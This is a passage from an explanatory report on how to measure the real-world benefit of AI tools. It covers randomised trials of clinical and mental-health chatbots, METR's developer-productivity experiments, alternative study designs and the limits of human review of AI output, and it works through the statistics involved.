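Randomising clinicians rather than patients also leaves few units to balance between the groups. The 2025 study split the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups. The 2026 trial apparently did not, and its groups drew on the clinics very unevenly, which matters a great deal for the result. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and 24 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585.

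A trial can also be designed to measure leakage. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered patients a chatbot before their appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. They randomly chose two thirds of the physicians and offered the chatbot to a random half of their patients. The other physicians' patients were not offered it. If seeing patients who had used the chatbot had changed how physicians worked, patients without it would have received different care from the two groups of physicians. Their care was much the same, so it was reasonable to compare patients who saw the same physician. But only about one in twelve patients in the group with chatbot offers used it, and heavier use might still affect other patients' care.

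### What to compare it with

Trials of chatbots for well-being often use a waiting-list control group, which carries on as before and gets the product after the trial. This is cheap, and it is a realistic comparison if people would otherwise have no help. However, people with the product also get attention and expect to feel better, while people on the list know they are missing out. When everyone reports their own mood, researchers cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of taking part. An active control, which gives the other group something else to do, comes closer to separating the two.

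Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to have a published trial with clinical results, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). The trial's participants had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, on 486 students at three US institutions for six weeks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

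The longest of these trials gave 400 pregnant women and new mothers from racial and ethnic minorities either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book for a year. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) and *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) summarise the paper, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. The chatbot is probably Rosie, since Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot* lists a trial with the same planned size, similar entry criteria and the same children's-book control.

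| Tool | Compared with | Difference at follow-up | Claim the comparison can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Symptoms fell more with the chatbot | Better than waiting |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Small gains in positive mood, belonging and resilience, and less loneliness; none in depression, anxiety or stress | Slightly better than waiting, on some measures |
| Personal advice from GPT-4o | Chatting to GPT-4o about hobbies | None in well-being after two to three weeks | No clear advantage over casual conversation |
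| Maternal health chatbot | A monthly children's book | None in anxiety or depression after a year | No clear advantage over a book |

The chatbots did better than a waiting list and no better than another activity. The gains may have come from attention and expectation, but the trials also differed in their products, participants and length. Therabot's participants had symptoms that could improve, whereas the mothers did not need to be anxious or depressed to join. A trial of Woebot, an older mental health chatbot, is a closer match for the mothers. *Mental Health Chatbot Woebot Shown to Help with Postpartum Depression and Anxiety* (Shroff, 2025) reports large improvements over a waiting list at six weeks. However, this trial and the mothers' trial still tested different products, as well as using different comparison groups.

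Investigators can compare an AI system with both an existing treatment and a waiting list in one trial. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which 995 distressed students received an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores than the therapy group, which is a much stronger result than having lower scores than the waiting-list group.

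An active control has limits too. In the advice trial, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being straight after the conversation than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75% later said they had followed the advice. The trial is good evidence that asking GPT-4o for advice did not improve well-being more than chatting to it. It cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it, because every participant talked to it.

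The best comparison is whatever people would use instead, and a common mistake is to report a gain over one alternative as a gain over all of them. For Penda, the alternative was its usual care, and the control group in the 2026 trial used the same record system with AI Consult switched off. Korom and colleagues report that earlier software and training had already raised adherence to guidelines there from 40% to over 90%, so the same tool might do more in a clinic without that software and training.

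### Which outcome to count

Korom and colleagues measured errors by having a panel of 108 physicians review the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. For every 14 visits in which the clinician had access to the tool, about one fewer had a treatment error, and for every 18, about one fewer had a diagnostic error. Clinicians make such errors often, so a few thousand visits were enough to detect the difference.

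These reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician examines a patient's chest but does not write it down, a reviewer may mark an error that the patient never experienced. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better record-keeping would have the most direct effect. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The reviewers also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

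Two AI graders from OpenAI scored the records by the same criteria and found a bigger reduction in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians did (13%). Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because an LLM had helped shape the notes.

The 2025 study had much less evidence about what happened to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' later behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got what they wanted.

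Agweyu and colleagues chose a main outcome much closer to what patients care about. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. The researchers obtained an outcome for about 99% of the patients.

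The notes improved in this trial as well. The odds of reviewers rating a diagnosis more highly were 1.74 times as great when the clinician had the tool. Yet the trial found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or managed high blood pressure, and patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, which limits how far better decisions can reduce treatment failure.

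Investigators must often choose between a common outcome that is distant from patients' interests and a rare one that matters more to them. Hospital admission and death matter most, but only 31 patients in the trial were admitted or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Investigators who choose the common outcome should not report it as if it were the rare one.

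### How many people to enrol

The sample size depends on how often the outcome occurs and on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose treatment fails for a share p₁ of patients without the tool and p₂ with it. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement is real. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%,

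n = 7.85 × [0.0196 + 0.0157] / 0.004² ≈ 17,300 patients per group.

The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of patients.

This formula treats every patient as independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes because some clinicians are better than others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. If each clinician sees m patients, the sample has to grow by a factor known as the design effect:

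design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93. Even this small correlation nearly doubles the size of the trial, to about 33,500 patients per group, or some 710 clinicians in all.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, if clustered by clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,500 |
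| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 33,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 141,000 |

Following each clinician for longer adds little information. At this correlation, 94 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 49 independent patients, and the equivalent number can't exceed 100 however many patients are added. An underpowered trial therefore usually needs more clinicians. A common mistake is to randomise clinicians but analyse patients as if each had been randomised separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

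Agweyu and colleagues allowed for clustering, with a design effect of 1.5, and set a target of 9,000 patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They later attributed the trial's limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected, but the control group's failure rate was the 2% they had planned for. They had been optimistic about the size of the benefit. With the number of patients they enrolled, the trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real fall from 2.0% to 1.6% as statistically significant.

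Such a fall would have been worth detecting, because the LLM cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per thousand. If it prevented four treatment failures per thousand patients, preventing each one would have cost $10, excluding software, training and clinicians' time. Investigators often start with the number of people they can afford to enrol, then calculate the smallest effect the trial can detect. If that effect is much larger than the smallest worthwhile one, a null result is likely and won't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

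### When people ignore the offer

In the Sichuan experiment, patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they were offered it (17.1%). Comparing users with everyone else would bring back the selection bias that randomisation had removed, because users were younger, more often male and employed, and more likely to be first-time visitors.

The advice trial gives an example of how this can mislead. People who followed GPT-4o's advice on a personal problem had larger gains in well-being than people who ignored it. The same was true of people who followed its suggestions about hobbies. People who act on any advice may simply be more motivated or optimistic.

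Chen and colleagues instead compared all visits with an offer of the chatbot to all visits without one. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs to know this difference, called the intention-to-treat effect. The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points.

A patient deciding whether to use the chatbot needs a different figure, the effect on compliers, who use it if offered. Random assignment puts about the same share of compliers in both groups. For everyone else the offer changes nothing, so the whole difference comes from the compliers:

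intention-to-treat effect = take-up × effect on compliers + (1 − take-up) × 0.

Dividing both sides by take-up gives

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / take-up = −4.6 / 0.171 ≈ −27 percentage points.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of the offer, percentage points | Effect on compliers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | −2.2 | −13 |
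| Antibiotics prescribed | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The division assumes that the offer was random, that one patient's offer did not affect another patient, and that nobody in the control group used the chatbot. The hospital ensured the last of these by sending the link only to patients with the offer. If some controls had used the chatbot, take-up in the formula would have to be the difference in the rate of use between the groups, and the division would also assume that no patient would use the chatbot only when not offered it.

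The offer must also affect prescribing only through use of the chatbot, which is the hardest assumption to check. The hospital sent patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot, and this may have led some who ignored the link to prepare for their visit or ask another chatbot. If the message alone reduced prescribing by one percentage point among non-users, the effect on compliers would be −22 points instead of −27. Even if all the assumptions hold, the figure applies only to the 17% who took up the offer. Other patients might respond differently if persuaded to use the chatbot.

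It is unclear whether any of these changes helped patients, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that anyone's health improved. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines but recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, so patients arrived more inclined towards tests. Overprescribing is common in China, so fewer antibiotics may well be an improvement, but some patients may have missed a useful treatment or had a needless test. Total spending did not change significantly. The fall in return visits was only marginally significant, and it was not significant once the team allowed for patients clustering by physician.

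Patients offered the chatbot were, if anything, less satisfied with their visits. In a survey, 83.3% of them said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. 84.5% intended to follow the physician's advice in full, compared with about 90%, which is harder to explain by chance. The survey is weak evidence because only 13% of patients answered, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to answer. Hospital records showed no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Of the chatbot's users who answered, 84% rated it very helpful.

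Low take-up also greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. If only 17.1% of the people offered a system use it, its average effect across everyone offered it is about a sixth of its effect on users. Detecting this smaller effect takes roughly 1/0.171², or 34, times as many people as a trial in which everyone uses the system.

The benefit of AI Consult depends more on whether clinicians act on it than on whether they have it on. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left red signals unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those without it. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool, praised those who used it well and told each one how they compared with colleagues. Their rate of unresolved red signals fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors was 12.7%, compared with 4.3% in the earlier period. The coaching may not explain all of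 the change, because Penda did not randomise it and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. In 1,000 consultations with a red signal, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The trial's main results are therefore for routine use, while those of the 2025 study are for AI Consult with active coaching. This may partly explain why the results look so different.

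### Analysing the result

Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool in the 2026 trial (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and when failures are rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks. The adjusted estimate is therefore that the tool reduced treatment failure by a little under a quarter.

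Figures can reverse like this when the groups draw patients from the clinics in different proportions. In the invented example below, the tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, but most patients in the group with the tool attend the clinic with sicker patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
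| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The bottom row mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of attending a different clinic. The fairer comparison is within each clinic.

This is the most likely explanation for the reversal in the Kenyan trial, because the clinics' shares were so uneven. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows each clinic and each clinician a different underlying failure rate. Their estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The adjusted figure also depends on the model's assumptions, because there were only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two each on average. Balancing the groups within clinics at the start would have reduced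 the need for statistical adjustment.

The adjusted estimate is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The team estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.13).

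"Not significant" means that the trial could not rule out zero effect, not that it showed the effect was zero. Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than their interval supports. Their discussion concludes more carefully that a large benefit is unlikely but a smaller one remains possible. The odds ratio for death or hospital admission was also 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out harm as large as a near doubling of the odds.

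A trial can show that a system has no worthwhile benefit only if its interval excludes every benefit worth having. The trial with new mothers comes closer to this than the Kenyan trial. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the chatbot group was 0.23 points lower after a year, with an interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. For anxiety, scored from 0 to 21, it was 0.10 points higher, with an interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher. Both trials found "no significant difference", but the mothers' trial makes an average improvement of much more than a point unlikely.

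The trial team has to settle all of this in an analysis plan before anyone sees the results. In the Kenyan trial, adding patients' age, sex, diagnosis and a few other factors to the model changed the odds ratio from 0.77 to 0.72 and the p-value from 0.13 to 0.07. Both models are defensible, so a team that could choose between them afterwards could pick the one that made its tool look more promising.

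The plan should also specify whom to exclude and how to handle missing outcomes. A strict intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 254 patients who had seen more than one clinician, though the numbers were similar in the two groups. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. These are small shares of the sample, but each group had only about 100 failures, so the missing patients' outcomes could affect the result.

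The more outcomes a trial tests, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by chance. Cachia and colleagues tested twelve in the Flourish trial and found significant differences over time in six, more than chance would usually produce. But the p-values for those six ranged from about 0.02 to 0.05, so none would survive a strict correction for twelve tests. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and holds shares. Naming one main outcome in the trial plan helps protect a team with such ties from mistaking a chance result for a benefit, and from the suspicion that it picked the results that suited it.

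### What to report

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set out 33 guidelines for trials like these in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They cite systematic reviews in medicine that found small samples, missing randomisation and poor transparency. They also note that studies of how AI affects human performance often omit the model's version, its prompts and settings, the interface design, or how the researchers checked whether people used the AI as instructed. Without these details, readers cannot tell which product a result applies to, especially once the developer has updated it.

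CONSORT-AI, a checklist for medical researchers, adds 14 items to the standard list for reporting randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. Agweyu and colleagues followed it. They name the GPT-4o release and settings, and have published the full prompt, protocol and analysis plan. They describe the result as a benchmark for its time, since newer models are likely to do better. Their paper came out in June 2026, eleven months after the last patient enrolled.

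Better reporting does not increase a trial's statistical power, and stricter standards of evidence mean that trials need even more patients. For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05. At that level, detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6% would take about 57,000 patients per group after allowing for clustering, up from 33,500. Penda has a little over 100 clinical officers, so it could not run such a trial alone in any reasonable time. Several clinic networks could run it together if they tested the same version of a tool and measured the same outcome. Kelly and colleagues point out that studies currently differ so much in their definitions, outcomes and analyses that policymakers cannot combine the findings.

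## Measuring the benefit when there is no clean comparison group

A randomised trial needs people who are willing to go without the system, and a system that stays the same until the trial is over. Once most people in a trade rely on AI, the few who agree to work without it are unlikely to be typical. Developers also update their models often, and may replace the one being tested before the results come out.

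### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its own trial (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting up large projects so that each task would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

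*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
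| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers its later data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect on developers' speed had changed. The estimates for returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup, but both later intervals include zero. More developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

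In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial recalls also withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore somewhat overstate how much AI slowed the developers' work as a whole.

### Which way withholding biases the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are ordinary and each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. The other four suit AI well and each take 5 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. The table shows the expected result of a trial, depending on which tasks the developer submits.

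| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 18.8 | −41% |
| Six ordinary, one that suits AI | 17 | 12.8 | −25% |
| Six ordinary | 12 | 10.8 | −10% |

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks the developer submits, so −10% is right for the six ordinary ones but a poor estimate for all ten. Withholding the tasks that gain most from AI makes AI look less useful than it is, and the same happens if the developers who gain most stay away. Withholding tasks on which AI is little help would bias the estimate the other way, but developers have less reason to do that because nobody makes them use AI.

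Abandoning tasks after assignment can distort the estimate more. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but abandons any long one that has to be done without AI, the finished tasks will average 2 hours without AI and 1.88 hours with it, an apparent saving of 6%. Adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take, as METR's analysis appears to do, should remove part of this bias.

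*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to estimate roughly how much the missing tasks might matter. AI reduced task time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, the overall estimate would rise to 20%. This adjustment can't correct for tasks nobody saw, some of which may have had far larger savings, such as 90% for a task cut from 20 hours to 2.

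METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before. Both seem likely, but the trial can't show how much more AI was helping.

### Asking people and reading transcripts

METR has also tried to measure the benefit of AI without a control group. In a survey published in May 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had affected the value and speed of their work. The median answer was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and made their tasks 3 times as fast. Speed can increase more than value because some of the faster tasks matter little. For example, AI might let a researcher build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one.

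Like the developers in the first trial, respondents had to guess how their work would have gone without AI. They estimated a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, although METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. Both results could be right, because the respondents were mostly different people answering a different question. But METR's own staff, who know that developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could check public work by two of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

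METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses an LLM instead of people to estimate the time saved. The LLM read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff spent gave savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. In a check of 34 estimates, the model tended to give longer times than people did, and staff used AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. They also spent part of the day on other things. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the speed and spends four hours in meetings gets (4 × 4 + 4) / 8 = 2.5 times as much done, even if every task was worth doing.

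The estimates from the trial and the transcripts therefore err in opposite directions. They also cover different people, and the range from a 4% saving to a thirteenfold one is too wide to be much use to an employer.

### Paying people to stop

If nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can create a comparison group by paying some users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The one-day break made the control group's experience more like the other group's, which the team hoped would reduce dropout and keep people from guessing the expected result.

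Over the two weeks, the people without AI became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). They also met people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These are small effects. The team found no significant difference in mood, general well-being or time spent working, though the result for working time doesn't show that people got as much done.

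Everyone knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. The two-week group earned an $80 bonus for keeping to the rules, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and the money may have affected some answers. About 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the control group completed the final survey, so the people who remained may no longer have been comparable. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 19% had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

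The experiment also shares METR's selection problem, since only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR puts little weight on the answers because the question was hypothetical, but anyone who meant it would have turned down $40. Higher payments would bring in more of these people, and varying the payment at random would show whether the effects differ for people who need more money to stop using AI.

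### Losing a tool after relying on it

Paying people to stop measures what happens when current users lose AI, which may differ from what they gained by adopting it. Suppose a translator finished 10 pages a day before using AI and would still do so today if they had never adopted it. After a year with AI they finish 14. If the tool disappears, they manage only 8 at first because they are out of practice:

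cost of losing the tool = benefit of adopting it + (pages if never adopted − pages just after losing it) = 4 + (10 − 8) = 6.

The translator's drop in output after losing the tool overstates the benefit of adopting it by 2 pages. If the translator had instead learned from the tool and managed 12 pages without it, the drop would be only 2 pages and would understate the benefit. Both outcomes are plausible, since Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from AI Consult, while people who had GPT-5 for a few maths problems did worse once it was gone.

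A firm needs to know the effect of losing a tool when deciding whether to cancel a subscription, and the benefit of adopting it when deciding whether to buy one. Because these effects can differ, Zhao and colleagues' result does not prove that ChatGPT made people lonelier when they started using it. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts for longer. That would fit with users gradually losing contact with others, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

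### Comparisons that let most people keep using AI

Other designs ask less of participants, but each answers a narrower question and needs an assumption of its own.

| Design | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Paid deactivation | What happens when current users stop for a while? | People who accept the payment respond like those who refuse it |
| Randomised encouragement | What does using the system do for people who need a push to use it? | The push affects the outcome only through use |
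| Staggered roll-out | What does access do in the first weeks or months? | Without the system, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Standing holdout | What does long-term access to this product add? | People in the holdout do not drop out at a different rate or get the product another way |
| Version comparison | Is the new version better than the old one? | The two groups differ only in which version they get |

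In a randomised encouragement design, everyone is free to use the system, and a random half get a reminder, a lesson or a discount. If this raises use from 50% to 70% and average exam scores by 1 point, the average effect on the people it persuaded is 1 / 0.2 = 5 points. This calculation assumes that the encouragement affects scores only by changing use, so a lesson that also taught exam technique would make it invalid. The design works badly once nearly everyone already uses the system. If encouragement raises use from 90% to 95%, a trial needs about 1 / 0.05² = 400 times as many people as one with full compliance, and its result applies only to the 5% whom the encouragement persuaded. The design is better suited to a new feature that few people have tried.

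Staggered roll-outs use the fact that companies often release a product in stages anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of how AI affects people's performance. One saw roll-outs as a cheap opportunity that companies and academics mostly miss. If the company draws the order by lot, it has a randomised trial for as long as some people are still waiting. If it goes region by region, researchers can compare how much each region changed. Say schools in the north get a tutoring tool in January, and average scores rise from 60 to 68 by May. Schools in the south are still waiting, and their scores rise from 55 to 59. The estimated effect is

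(68 − 60) − (59 − 55) = 4 points.

This estimate is right only if northern scores would also have risen by 4 points without the tool. Similar trends in earlier years would make that more believable. The comparison ends when the south gets the tool, so a roll-out rarely shows the effect of a year of use.

A standing holdout lasts longer. The company keeps a small random share of users without a feature for a year or more while everyone else gets it. With ten million users, a 1% holdout has 100,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in some bad outcome from 2.0% to 1.8%, the holdout needs only about

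7.85 × 0.0196 / 0.002² ≈ 38,000 people,

because the other group is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty. The holdout also avoids some problems of long trials that Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe, such as people dropping out or behaving unnaturally because they have to chat on a schedule. But the company still has to measure something that matters to users, which may mean a survey, and has to be willing (or obliged) to keep the holdout going. People without the feature can also switch to a rival's. The holdout then measures what this product adds to a market full of similar ones, which may be close to nothing even if AI as a whole helps a great deal.

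Comparing two versions of an AI model avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's latest measurement of this kind is a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they wanted to use AI for. The result covers a single task with a clear score, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

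METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace of research inside one company rather than the benefit to users. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Problems during a study

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. The studies discussed had a median of 110 participants, and nearly half of the studies were about misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The same difficulties affect studies of benefit.

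Models can change while a study is running. One practitioner found that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone in the AI group gets an update on the same day, the groups stay comparable, but the result is for a product that changed partway through. If participants in that group get different versions, they no longer all receive the same treatment. Practitioners therefore want developers to guarantee a snapshot, a version that stays fixed until the study ends. This makes the result easier to interpret, but users may have moved on to something else by the time it is published.

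The benefit people get from a model can also change as they learn to use it. A practitioner at an AI company expected complete novices to gain little at first, and perhaps much more after six months of learning. A trial with novices can therefore measure a small benefit correctly but be a poor guide to how much they will benefit later. Researchers can measure participants' skill beforehand, divide skilled users evenly between the groups, or train everyone, provided they report whose benefit they measured.

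People in control groups often use AI anyway. Control patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If a tool raises scores by 10 points, and everyone in the treatment group uses it but so do 30% of the control group, the trial will find a difference of only 7 points. Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people cheated, so some let participants admit it at the end without penalty. Others block websites or hand out restricted laptops. Paying participants for good results makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

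Even an honest control group may be using more AI than it did a year ago, because companies keep adding it to search engines and office software. The measured benefit of a product can then fall because the alternative has improved, even if the product is as good as ever.

### When a result carries over to the next version

A participant in METR's first trial thought that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. Results don't all expire that quickly, and a version comparison can extend the life of an older trial. Suppose students offered version 1 of a tutor score 6 points higher than students offered a web search, with a confidence interval from 3 to 9. The developer then randomly assigns similar students to version 1 or version 2, and the interval for version 2's advantage runs from −2 to +3. Even at the worst end of both intervals, version 2 is still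 better than a web search:

3 − 2 = 1 point.

The old result still applies as long as the students and the exam are similar and web search has not improved much. After another update with the same interval, the worst case would be 1 − 2 = −1, so the developer would need a new comparison with web search.

If the old and new versions of a model haven't been compared, knowing why the first result occurred helps in judging whether it still holds. The Oxford trial's finding of no benefit may soon be out of date, because a model that asks about missing symptoms would remove one of its causes. A finding of benefit can go out of date just as quickly, since an update can make a product worse, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025. Findings about people probably last longer. Developers misjudged how much time AI saved them in 2025, and even with a better model they could not see how long the work would have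 taken without it.

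## How much AI work people can check by hand

When a trial isn't possible, or is too small to detect a rare harm, developers and auditors can still inspect what an AI system produces. Four things limit how much they learn this way. There are usually too many outputs to read, reviewers stop paying attention, their changes can make good work worse, and some losses don't show in the output. Hiring more reviewers mainly helps with the number of outputs.

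### Too many outputs to read

Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reading them all would take

10,000,000 × 3 / 60 = 500,000 hours a day.

A reviewer can read 160 conversations in an eight-hour day, so the service would need 62,500 reviewers working each day to read every conversation. If each reviewer works five days a week, it would have to employ 87,500. A team of 100 could read 16,000 conversations a day, or 0.16% of the total.

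If one conversation in 10,000 contains disastrous advice, the service produces 1,000 such conversations a day and the team will come across one or two of them. The team can still estimate how common a problem is from a random 0.16% of conversations, but it will miss nearly all the users who got the bad advice.

Three minutes is also probably too short to check much of what AI now produces. In a post on why human review can't keep up, Monperrus points out that a competent developer writes a few hundred lines of careful code a day, while an LLM generates as much in seconds. Code review used to work because the author and the reviewer worked at similar speeds. Monperrus expects overloaded reviewers to check less carefully and eventually to approve everything without looking.

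### Reviewers stop paying attention

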